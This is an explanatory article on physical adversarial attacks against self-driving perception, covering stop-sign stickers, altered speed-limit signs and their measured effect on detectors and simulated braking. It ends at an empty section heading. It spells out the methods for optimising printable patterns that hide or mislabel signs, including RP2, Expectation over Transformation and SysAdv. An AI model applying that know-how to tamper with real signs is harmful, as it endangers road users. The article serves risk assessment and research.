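# Physical adversarial attacks on autonomous-vehicle perception and what they show about road risk

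## How driving systems read the road and what an attack must achieve

A physical adversarial attack on a vehicle changes the scene around it, or the light reaching its sensors, so that its driving system misperceives the road. The attacker does not break into the software. Researchers have carried out such attacks with stickers on stop signs, tape on speed-limit signs, marks on the road surface and projected images, and some worked on cars sold to the public. It is harder to determine how much danger these attacks add to real roads.

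For a misread sign to hurt someone, the error has to get through the rest of the driving system and make the vehicle do something wrong when somebody is in the way and nobody corrects the mistake. How likely that is depends on how the system works and who is responsible for driving.

### From a camera image to the brakes

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph. Its forward camera records a stream of images in which the sign is a patch of pixels that grows as the car gets closer. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes the next steps as a pipeline. Software filters and aligns the sensor data, then trained models find and classify the objects in it. The output is a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels, which planning and control software uses to drive the car.

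An object detector finds the sign. The detector is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that developers adjust by training it on labelled images. For each image, it returns a set of boxes, each with a label ("stop sign") and a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold.

Detectors make mistakes on ordinary roads, so driving systems generally do not act on a single image. A tracker links detections across images. It uses a stop sign's last few positions to predict where the sign should appear next, then matches that prediction to the new detections. The tracker usually accepts a new object only after several matches, and keeps it for a short time after the detector loses it. Once the tracker has accepted the sign, the planner computes a speed that falls to zero at the stop line, and the controller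 compares that speed with the car's actual speed and sets the brakes. As the car slows, the next image changes, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop. In a closed-loop test, the system's decisions move the vehicle and so change the images it receives next.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) puts the braking distance from 30 mph at around 15 m, so a car that first detects a stop sign 10 m away cannot stop in time. If the car detects the sign at 30 m, and for long enough for the tracker to confirm it, the planner probably has all the information it needs, even if the detector then misses the sign in a few images. An attacker who wants the car to run the sign therefore has to keep it undetected from the distance at which the detector would normally pick it up down to the braking point, across many images.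 The small research cars in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) process 30 images a second. At that rate, a car doing 30 mph moves about 45 cm between images and records roughly 67 of them between 45 m and 15 m from the sign.

Many cars on sale have a further safeguard, possibly an accidental one. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in force until the car has passed its position, however long that takes. They call this design spatial memorization. Object tracking, by comparison, typically holds a lost detection for less than three seconds.

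Some vehicles don't have this chain of separate modules. Tesla's announcement of Full Self-Driving version 15, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), refers to an "end-to-end driving network". In an end-to-end design, developers train the steps from camera images to driving commands together. An outside tester may then have no list of detected signs to inspect, and would have to judge an attack by what the car does.

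### Who is driving, and with which sensors

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. The main distinction for road risk is whether a system leaves a human driver responsible.

A driver-assistance system (Levels 0 to 2) steers, brakes or warns while a human driver remains responsible. At Level 1 it controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 both. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, counts warnings and emergency braking as Level 0, but SAE International leaves them out of its scheme because they act only for a moment. NHTSA says every vehicle now on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times. That includes cars with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that some owners use for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's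 *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). The levels describe roles that designers assign, so a driver who has stopped watching the road is still the driver in SAE International's terms. Tesla uses a camera to monitor attention, but how much protection a human gives against a misread sign has to be measured and can't be inferred from the level alone.

At Level 3, the system drives but a person must take over on request. NHTSA describes this level as not widely available. A driverless vehicle (Level 4) drives within set limits with no human ready to take over. A Level 5 vehicle would work on all roads in all conditions, but nobody sells one.

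Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest driverless service in the United States. It operates in 15 metropolitan areas and gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo to add nearly 250 square miles to robotaxi service areas*. In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf (2026) puts its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars. Tesla's Robotaxi service is much smaller. It had driven nearly 2 million miles without driver supervision by the end of September 2026, in parts of six metropolitan areas, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. Its cars in California still carry a safety driver. Tesla aims to let customers' own cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the zones where Robotaxi already runs, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and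 only inside Robotaxi zones*.

Waymo and Tesla equip their cars very differently. Gupta and Passerone list 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for Waymo's current system. (A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses; a radar uses radio waves and also measures speed.) For Tesla they list 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar. They also list a radar for Tesla, but describe the system as vision-only in the same table entry, so the radar is doubtful. Tesla's driverless Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, also relies on cameras, eight of which feed its software, according to Teslarati's *Tesla makes good on its Cybercab promise in just two weeks*.

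Sensor fusion, which combines cameras, lidar, radar or maps into one estimate of the scene, hinders some attacks more than others. Lidar and radar measure an object's position and shape, but the system relies on the camera to read signs. Lidar can therefore expose a phantom (a flat projected or displayed image that a driving system treats as real) much more easily than an altered speed limit. For signs, a map that already records them is a more useful check. Waymo maps its cities before it serves them. In Madrid, where it plans to arrive in 2027, human drivers will map the streets first, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). A map can be out of date, for instance at roadworks with temporary signs.

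Driverless fleets have some human supervision. Stumpf notes that Waymo needs teleoperators, who assist its cars remotely. But a car travelling at 30 mph covers the last 15 m before a stop line in just over a second, so a remote operator has almost no chance of catching a missed sign.

### How an adversarial example works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong. Write $x$ for the image, $f$ for the model, $y$ for the correct answer and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change $d$ that solves

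$$\max_{d}\; L\big(f(x+d),\,y\big) \quad \text{with } |d_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i.$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small, often too small for a person to notice. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters to make $L$ small on a fixed set of images, whereas the attacker leaves those parameters alone and changes the image to make $L$ large.

A small $d$ can do a lot because an image contains so many numbers. One of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values each, has about 150,000. If the model's score responds to value $i$ with strength $w_i$, then shifting every value by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction moves the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, and 150,000 tiny effects can add up to a large one. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out. (Real networks do not respond in this simple additive way, but for small changes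 it is a fair approximation.)

The attacker in this formula edits pixels after the camera has recorded them, which requires access to the vehicle's computer. Nguyen and colleagues assume this access for their digital attacks. But someone with such access could also overwrite the steering commands directly, an attack the researchers test too. A physical attacker needs only to reach the roadside or shine a light at it.

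In exchange, that attacker gives up control over individual pixels. A printer cannot reproduce every colour, and the camera blurs fine detail, especially when the sign is far away and fills only a few pixels. The viewing angle changes as the car approaches, and sun, shadow and headlights change the colours. Jia and Lu (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the constant change in the sign's position and in the quality of the video makes purely digital adversarial examples ineffective in the physical world. The physical attacker has to find one fixed change that works across many views:

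$$\max_{d \in P}\; \operatorname*{average}_{t}\; L\big(f(t(x+d)),\,y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the sign, $t$ is a viewing condition (such as distance, angle or lighting), and $P$ is the set of changes that someone could print and attach. A single $d$ chosen to work best on average across views can never do better than a separate $d$ tailored to each view, so making the attack robust weakens it somewhat. But the changes in $P$ don't have to stay within a tiny $\varepsilon$. A sticker can be plainly visible, as long as passers-by take it for graffiti or wear and nobody removes it.

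### Kinds of attack and what the attacker knows

A hiding attack prevents the system from detecting a real sign or object, which might lead a car to drive past a stop line. An appearing attack makes the system detect a sign or object that is not there, which might make the car brake hard for no reason. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) also lists miscategorisation, in which the detector finds the sign but gives it the wrong label. For example, stickers can make a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and tape can make a car read a speed limit as higher than it is.

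Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's structure and parameters and can calculate how each part of the image affects the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this information. Carmakers do not publish their models, and Wang, Xie and colleagues know of no generally effective way to reverse-engineer them. The realistic option against a car on sale is therefore a transfer attack, in which the attacker designs the change on a publicly available substitute model and then tries it on the real target. Transfer can succeed because models trained on similar images for the same task tend to learn similar features. It can also fail completely, so a high white-box success rate is weak evidence that an attack will work on a car whose software the attacker has never seen.

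### Fooled image, wrong action, crash

Accounts of these attacks often conflate three outcomes. The first is that the attack fools the model on a single camera image, and frame-level success is the share of images on which it does. The second is system-level success, in which the whole driving system does the wrong thing, such as passing the stop line or, in a car that only displays signs, showing the driver no sign. The third is a crash.

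Early research mainly measured perception errors. *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) describes the existing work as still concerned with classification errors in static images. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues had already warned in *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) that fooling one or a few images in a video is not enough. In 2023, Wang, Luo and colleagues found that published work on hiding road objects had still measured only the detector's errors and left out the tracking, planning and control that follow.

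The first two outcomes can be far apart. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each of the 67 images from the 30 mph approach, independently of the other images. The chance that the detector misses the sign every time is then $0.9^{67}$, which is less than 0.1%. At 99% per image, it is about 51%. The true figure would be higher, perhaps much higher, because neighbouring images look nearly alike, so misses come in runs, and because a tracker that waits for several detections can miss the sign even if the detector finds it in a few images. Still, an attack with a reported success rate of 90% per image could almost never make a car run a stop sign.

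If a car remembers the signs it detects, an appearing attack may need to fool the detector only once. On the same assumptions, a detector that accepts a fake sign in only 10% of images will almost certainly accept it at least once.

Whether a wrong action causes a crash depends on things outside the driving system. A car that rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction breaks the law but hits nobody. If there is traffic on the other road, the outcome depends on speeds and gaps, whether the other driver brakes, and, in a driver-assistance car, whether the person at the wheel notices in time. A wrong speed limit on the dashboard matters only if the driver or the cruise control acts on it. Some wrong actions do harm without a collision. *Beyond Crash* (2026) cites work in which innocuous-looking roadside conditions make a cautious planner stop and stay stopped. Calculating the risk on real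 roads also requires knowing how often anyone attempts such an attack, which laboratory tests cannot measure.

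## Stickers on stop signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and got a neural network to classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), searches for one printed pattern that works across many views of the sign.

### How RP2 designs a sticker

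The attacker first photographs a stop sign from various distances and angles and in different light. Software then creates variants of these photographs with random crops, brightness changes and geometric distortions. Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs as well as simulated changes because simulation alone may miss some physical effects.

The attacker also chooses which parts of the sign the stickers may cover. A mask $M$ marks these areas with a one for every pixel inside a sticker and a zero everywhere else. Multiplying the change $d$ by $M$ removes it from the rest of the sign and from the background, which the attacker can't control. The mask can also shape the stickers like ordinary graffiti.

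A computer then searches for the sticker colours that solve

$$\min_{d}\;\; \lambda\,\lVert M\cdot d\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS}(M\cdot d) \;+\; \operatorname*{average}_{i}\; L\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\cdot d)),\,y^*\big)$$

The last term measures how well the sticker fools the model. Here $x_i$ is one photograph from the set and $y^*$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants, in this case "speed limit 45". The loss $L$ now measures how far the model's answer is from $y^*$, so the attacker makes it small, whereas an attacker who wants any wrong answer makes the loss on the correct answer large. $T_i$ fits the sticker to the photograph, so if the sign is tilted in photograph $i$, $T_i$ tilts the sticker in the same way. Because the loss is averaged over the whole set, a pattern that works very well from one spot but fails elsewhere has a high average loss.

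The first term measures the size of the change, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. A larger $\lambda$ gives a fainter, less conspicuous pattern.

NPS stands for non-printability score, which Eykholt and colleagues took from earlier work on printed glasses that fool face recognition. For the set $R$ of colours in the sticker and the set $P$ of colours that the printer can produce,

$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{c \in R}\;\prod_{p \in P} |c - p|.$$

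If the printer can produce colour $c$, one of the factors is zero, so $c$ adds nothing to the score. A colour far from every colour in $P$ adds a lot, so the search moves away from it.

RP2 is a white-box attack, so it uses the model's internals to calculate how each pixel of the sticker affects the total. It then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that improves the total, and repeats both steps.

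Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed the averaging idea at about the same time and named it Expectation over Transformation. Their version relies on simulation alone. At each step of the search, the computer draws a new random batch of transformations $t$, such as rotations, changes of size and lighting, and camera noise. It looks for an altered object $x'$ that solves

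$$\max_{x'}\; \operatorname*{average}_{t}\; \log P\big(y^* \mid t(x')\big) \quad \text{with } \operatorname*{average}_{t}\; \mathrm{dist}\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big) < \varepsilon.$$

$P$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer. The limit applies to how different the object looks in the camera image after the transformation, not to how much the attacker altered its surface.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a standard classifier of everyday objects. They altered 1,000 images and put each through 1,000 random transformations, and on average the classifier gave the chosen wrong answer 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to make the classifier label it a rifle. The classifier did so in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints, and labelled it a turtle in two. The attack worked less well on a printed baseball,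 which the classifier labelled espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10. They found that fooling the classifier from a wider range of viewpoints generally requires a larger change to the object, which helps explain why patterns for road signs are so visible.

### What the RP2 tests measured

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two classifiers that they had built themselves, not a car. A classifier labels a picture that already consists mostly of one sign, whereas the detectors in a driving system have to find the sign first. One classifier distinguished 17 kinds of American sign and labeled 91% of its test images correctly. The other, which they trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in, labeled 95.7% correctly.

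In the stationary tests, the researchers photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They counted an attack as a success only if the classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen and recognised a clean sign from the same position. Abstract stickers succeeded at all 15 positions against the American classifier and at 12 against the German one. Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering succeeded at 10, and all five failures were within 10 feet of the sign. Some successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the American classifier gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 37% and "stop" 31%.

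The drive-by tests used video of the sign filmed with a phone on a car, which started about 250 feet away and drove at up to 20 mph. Every tenth frame was classified. The abstract stickers produced the chosen wrong answer in 84.8% of those frames on the American classifier and 87.5% on the German one. A full-size poster of an altered stop sign produced it in 100% of them on the American classifier.

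The researchers had, though, cropped the sign out of each frame by hand before classification. When they repeated the sticker test with less exact, partly random crops, the share of images given their chosen wrong answer fell to 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers still misread 90% and 100% of the images, respectively.

### The objection that detectors are harder to fool

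Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that an adversarial pattern works only over a narrow range of distances, so a car would read the sign correctly in most of its images. They used three standard methods to alter pictures of stop signs, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. They then tested the photographs on YOLO, a detector that predicts boxes and labels in a single pass over the image. At 0.5 m, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those altered with one of the stronger methods. At 1.5 m the figures were 28% and 27%, so the alteration made almost no difference, although YOLO also missed most of the unaltered prints at that distance.

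Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with YOLO running on a camera in the car. The altered signs rarely caused an error. In one run, YOLO labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. Lu and colleagues concluded that a majority vote over recent frames would protect the car. But none of their three methods averages over viewpoints, the step that makes RP2 and the printed turtle work. Their result shows that ordinary digital patterns fail on the road, but leaves open whether a pattern could be built to work from most views.

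A few months later, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), the same group ran Eykholt and colleagues' images and videos of the RP2 signs through YOLO and through Faster R-CNN, a slower detector that first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary stop signs.

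Their explanation centred on cropping. Cropping every sign tightly and resizing it to the same small square makes distant and near signs look much alike, which removes most of the difficulty of changing distance. A detector has to place its own box, which rarely fits exactly, so the pattern reaches the labelling step shifted and rescaled. Detectors can also use the sign's surroundings as evidence. The RP2 classifiers worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves an attacker fewer pixels to overcome.

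I think the cropping argument is sound as a criticism of what RP2 had shown.

The test on YOLO and Faster R-CNN is weaker evidence that detectors are safe. Eykholt and colleagues had designed their stickers for a small sign classifier, so running them on two unrelated detectors was a transfer attack. It could have failed because detectors are hard to fool or because nobody had designed the pattern for a detector. By December, the objectors themselves had presented patterns that fooled both models, including on physical objects, though these patterns needed large changes to the image (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*).

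### Attacks on full detectors

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt's group found that the original RP2 changes were not enough to fool detectors. They extended the method to hide real objects and to make detectors report objects that weren't there. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues attacked the Faster R-CNN detector in *ShapeShifter* (2018). Faster R-CNN can propose many regions that contain the same sign, and a correct label on any one of them reveals it, so their method averages the loss over all the proposed regions as well as over simulated views.

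Researchers printed three altered stop signs, each a full sign with the word "STOP" still readable. They set each one up beside a real stop sign in a car park and filmed both from a car moving at 5 to 15 mph, starting about 200 feet away. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. It detected one altered sign as a stop sign in 1 of 405 frames, and the other two in 0 of 445 and 0 of 367. At least for this detector, the alterations kept working as the distance changed.

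Two later teams filmed only the last 25 to 30 m of the approach, at up to 30 km/h (about 19 mph). The table gives frame-level success in each team's drive-by tests.

| Test | Target model | What the researchers altered | Frame-level success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Two sign classifiers, given hand-cropped images | Stickers on a stop sign | Chosen wrong label: 84.8% and 87.5% |
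| Chen and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Whole printed stop signs | Not detected as a stop sign: over 99% |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v3 or Faster R-CNN | Stickers on a stop sign; a separate poster | Hiding: 60% to 75%; appearing: 63% to 81% |
| Jia and Lu | YOLO v5 | Specially made 40 km/h signs; a fake 5 km/h sign | Hiding: 96.5%; appearing: 60.5%; 40 read as 60: 92.9% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the teams used different signs and altered different amounts of each one. All the attacks were white-box, and in every case the researchers measured a model's output on recorded video, with no model driving the car.

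Zhao and colleagues best show how much these percentages depend on the setting. One of their sticker patterns hid a stop sign from YOLO v3 in 92.4% of frames indoors but in only 53% outdoors. A detector trained on street photographs learns to associate stop signs with poles and roadsides, so those surroundings help it find an altered sign. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed their patterns against realistic backgrounds, which raised average success from 31% to 53% on a straight approach between 25 m and 5 m. Disrupting the detector's intermediate calculations as well as its final output added another seven percentage points.

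Hiding attacks worked better far from the sign, averaging 89% success between 20 and 25 m and 70% between 10 and 15 m, because the detector has less detail at long range. They were therefore most effective before the braking point, which suits an attacker who wants a car to run a stop sign. Appearing attacks worked better close up.

They also measured success over each run of 100 consecutive frames. In most of the outdoor tests against YOLO v3, the attack succeeded in at least 93% of the frames in its best run. Most of the outdoor recordings had 600 to 1,000 frames for an approach of about 24 m, so if the camera moved steadily, 100 frames covered 2.5 to 4 m of road. A car at 30 mph covers that distance in less than a third of a second. In the recordings it took 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, which seems long enough to defeat a tracker.

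Jia and Lu ran tests in more kinds of weather and light. The hiding attack worked best in sunshine. Its success rate fell to 50% at some distances and angles on a cloudy day. At night it dropped below 70% in some cases because light reflecting off the sign washed out the pattern.

Signs altered to fool one detector had mixed results on others. Faster R-CNN never detected one of Chen and colleagues' altered signs as a stop sign in 367 frames, but when they tested seven other detectors on 15 indoor photographs of it, six found the stop sign every time. Another of their signs, designed to make Faster R-CNN detect a person, fooled some of the other models much more often. Zhao and colleagues found that success also depended on which detector was used to design the stickers. Outdoors, stickers designed on Faster R-CNN hid the sign from other detectors in 58% to 78% of frames, while those designed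 on YOLO v3 mostly hid it in less than 20%.

Jia and Lu's hiding attack also worked on four other detectors, at rates between 71% and 98%, but their attack to make those detectors read a 40 sign as 60 worked in only 0% to 59% of frames. They say a chosen misreading is harder to cause because the attack has to imitate another sign's features as well as destroy the real sign's, while hiding a sign only requires destroying its features. They had trained all five detectors on the same set of sign images, which probably made transfer easier than it would be against a carmaker's private model.

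### Making the pattern less conspicuous

Most of these patterns are easy to see. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes the RP2 stop signs as "far from subtle". According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), fooling a detector takes large changes that a camera can pick up, and road signs have such plain, uniform designs that any large change stands out.

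Attempts to tone the patterns down have made the attacks less effective. When Chen and colleagues made fainter versions of their signs, the share of indoor photographs in which Faster R-CNN labelled the sign a person fell from 87% to 13%. Zhao and colleagues tried stickers in a red close to the sign's own colour, which hid the sign in only about 30% of frames outdoors, while most of their other styles hid it in more than half.

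*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses image-generating networks to look for a better compromise between fooling the model and escaping drivers' notice. Earlier patches tend to cover the numbers or arrows in the middle of a sign, which drivers are trying to read, so this attack changes only the sign's edge. One network traces the sign's outline and a second generates a patch to fit it. The second network is trained to fool the sign-recognition model while matching the sign's colours, texture and balance of fine and coarse detail.

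Ji and colleagues report a best-case success rate of 90%. They tried the patches on four sign-recognition networks, tested how well the patches transferred between them, and photographed printed samples from several distances and angles. The networks are classifiers, like those RP2 fooled in 2017, so the objection about detectors applies to the edge patches too.

Text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions, are another source of patterns. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses them for appearing attacks on sign recognition. The patterns for these attacks can be designed more freely because they can go on a separate poster and do not have to blend into a real sign.

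## When a missed stop sign becomes a missed stop

In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues tested several of these stop-sign attacks on a complete driving system in simulation. The attacks hid the sign in up to 71.2% of images, but in the main tests none of them made the car cross the stop line.

### From filmed signs to a simulated drive

The study covered five pairings of attack and detector: RP2 against YOLO v2, Zhao and colleagues' stickers against YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN, and Jia and Lu's method against YOLO v3 and YOLO v5. None of the original teams could supply source code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt RP2 and the Jia and Lu method. For the sticker attack, they printed sign images that Zhao and colleagues had shared. Their version of RP2 hid the sign in 61.0% of images taken within 30 feet, close to the 63.5% originally reported.

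The researchers stood each printed sign beside a real road and filmed it with a phone on sunny days, at distances from 45 m down to 4 m. Earlier teams had often filmed while heading straight at the sign, which a car in its lane does not do. The researchers divided the distance into nine bands, most of them 5 m long, and calculated a detection rate for each band from at least 400 images.

The researchers simulated the driving on a map of San Francisco. They started with the simulator's perfect detections of the stop sign and randomly deleted some, matching how often the attack had hidden the sign in their footage from the same distance. If an attack hid the sign in 60% of the images in a distance band, the simulated car lost 60% of its detections in that band. The remaining detections went to a standard tracker, then to a planner from Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, and a speed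 controller from openpilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance system. The car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, starting from different positions. Crossing the stop line counted as a violation.

No pairing caused a violation at any speed at which the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign.

The 71.2% success rate for RP2 against YOLO v2 overstates the stickers' effect. It is the average of the nine distance bands, and YOLO v2 never detected even an unaltered sign beyond 20 m. Five of the nine bands therefore count as almost complete successes, although there were no detections for the stickers to prevent. Between 10 m and 20 m, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The stickers reduced detection only within 10 m, which is about the distance a car needs to stop from 25 mph.

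### Why the car still stopped

A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car braking hard at 6 m/s² needs about 10 m to stop from 25 mph, 15 m from 30 mph and 20 m from 35 mph. In their main tests, Wang and colleagues found that the tracker was always already tracking the sign before the car came within these distances.

At 30 mph, Zhao and colleagues' stickers cut YOLO v3's detection rate from 80.1% to 38.2% between 20 m and 25 m from the stop sign. But the car could still detect the sign from closer before it had to brake. Between 15 m and 20 m, the last band before the braking point, YOLO v3 detected the unaltered sign in every image and the altered one in 90.4%.

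A car at 30 mph covers those 5 m in about 0.37 seconds. At 20 images per second, an assumed but typical rate, it records seven images. If each image has a 9.6% chance of a miss, independently of the others, the chance of missing the sign in all seven is

$$0.096^7 \approx 7.5 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about one in 13 million.

This figure is too favorable to the car, because a tracker needs more than one detection to confirm a sign. Apollo's settings, one of three sets that Wang and colleagues tried, require four in a row. With those settings, a car that entered the band with no earlier detections would leave it without a confirmed sign in about 14% of approaches, even if misses were independent.

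Real misses are not independent either, because neighbouring images look alike. In the extreme case, the detector either sees the sign in all seven images or misses it in all seven, and the chance of seven misses is 9.6%, or about one approach in ten. The true figure lies somewhere between one in 13 million and one in ten, but the filmed detection rate alone is not enough to determine it.

Safety engineers have the same difficulty with ordinary faults. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on arguing that a perception system is safe, says developers need an explicit link between error rates on single images and the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors. That link changes with conditions. Precipitation, for example, can spoil many images in a row. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) tested how much the sequence matters for a simulated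 car following another vehicle. Detecting that vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

Making a tracker drop a sign it has already accepted is harder than preventing it from accepting the sign. Jia, Lu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the 2022 sign attack) calculated in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) that a tracker with commonly recommended settings drops an object only after 60 consecutive misses at 30 images per second. An attack with an independent 98% chance of success on each image would cause 60 consecutive misses about 30% of the time. Some trackers drop objects much sooner. In a worked example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stationary car after nine consecutive misses, and five more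 misses lead to a crash.

Trackers also introduce a new vulnerability. Jia and colleagues showed that shifting an object's detected position, rather than just erasing it, can make the tracker predict the wrong movement and lose the real object. On recorded street video, altering two or three frames was enough on average. They made these changes digitally, so the result does not show that a printed pattern at the roadside could do the same.

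### An attack designed around braking

Wang and colleagues then used their explanation to build a stronger attack, SysAdv. It optimises stickers with the existing methods, but for different views of the sign.

The first change corrects how often the sign appears at each size. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ has width $s = fL/D$ in the image, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. A car moving at a steady speed captures images at equal intervals along the road, so the share of images in which the sign's width is close to $s$ is proportional to $1/s^2$. The sign therefore looks small in most images. Earlier attacks gave equal weight to every size in their range, which overweighted close-up views.

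The second change leaves out distances that cannot affect the outcome. Beyond a certain distance the detector would not find even an unaltered sign, and inside the braking distance the car can no longer stop at the line. SysAdv concentrates on the stretch between the two. Narrowing the range also makes the search for a pattern easier. In one comparison, done entirely in simulation, an RP2 pattern designed for a narrow range of sizes hid the sign in 81% of images between 15 m and 20 m, compared with 1% for a pattern designed for a wide range.

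The researchers printed and filmed the new signs, then repeated the simulated drives. The table covers the cases where the car always stopped for an unaltered sign.

| Attack method and detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, SysAdv | Images with sign hidden, original and SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% | 71.2%, 87.8% |
| Jia and Lu, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% | 53.3%, 70.4% |
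| Jia and Lu, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% | 53.3%, 70.4% |
| Jia and Lu, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% | 41.0%, 62.3% |
| Jia and Lu, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% | 41.0%, 62.3% |
| Jia and Lu, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% | 41.0%, 62.3% |

With both changes, violations rose by around 70 percentage points on average. The first change alone raised them by 20 points, and the second alone by 28. The 10% result also needed an extra adjustment to the pattern. Without it, the car never crossed the line at that speed.

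The frame-level rates are a poor guide to these outcomes. SysAdv hid the sign from YOLO v5 in 62.3% of images and made the car miss every stop at 35 mph. The original RP2 attack hid it from YOLO v2 in 71.2% of images but caused no violations at 25 mph. The outcome depended on how far the car was from the sign when the detector missed it. At 35 mph the car has to start braking about 20 m from the line, and SysAdv hid the sign from YOLO v5 in around 98% of images between 20 m and 35 m. At 25 mph the car can start braking much closer to the line, and between 10 m and 15 m the same stickers worked in only about 4% of images.

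Gentler braking helps the attacker for the same reason. At 3.4 m/s², a car doing 35 mph needs about 36 m to stop. At that braking rate, Jia and Lu's original attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with another set. So the main result of zero violations depends on hard braking. The stickers may not be the only cause of these failures, though, since YOLO v5 detected an unaltered sign in only about a quarter of images between 35 m and 40 m.

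The result is also specific to stop signs. Wang and colleagues ran similar simulations with a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with a print that earlier researchers had designed to defeat person detectors. The original print led to collisions in about 47% of runs, and a SysAdv version in about 82%.

### What the simulation leaves out

Deleting detections at random makes each miss in a distance band independent of the last, which probably makes the original attacks look weaker and SysAdv look stronger than they are. It breaks up runs of misses that might have kept the sign out of the tracker under the original attacks, and it scatters the few detections that remain under SysAdv. Between 15 m and 20 m, SysAdv hid the sign from YOLO v3 in 94% of images. If the detections in the other 6% came close together on a real road, the tracker would confirm the sign on some approaches, so the true violation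 rate at 30 mph could be well below 100%.

Ten runs per setting are too few to rule out a moderate risk. If the true violation rate were 14%, ten runs would produce no violations about 22% of the time.

The attacks were white-box, against public detectors, some already a few years old. The simulated car lacked both a map that recorded the sign and the sign memory common in cars on sale. Either could defeat SysAdv even if its stickers worked as filmed. In *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving*, which they presented as a poster in 2022, Wang, Luo and colleagues had planned tests on a vehicle-sized research chassis, but the 2023 results come from simulation only. Wang and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the attack would work on a real driving system.

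### Closed-loop tests in 2025 and 2026

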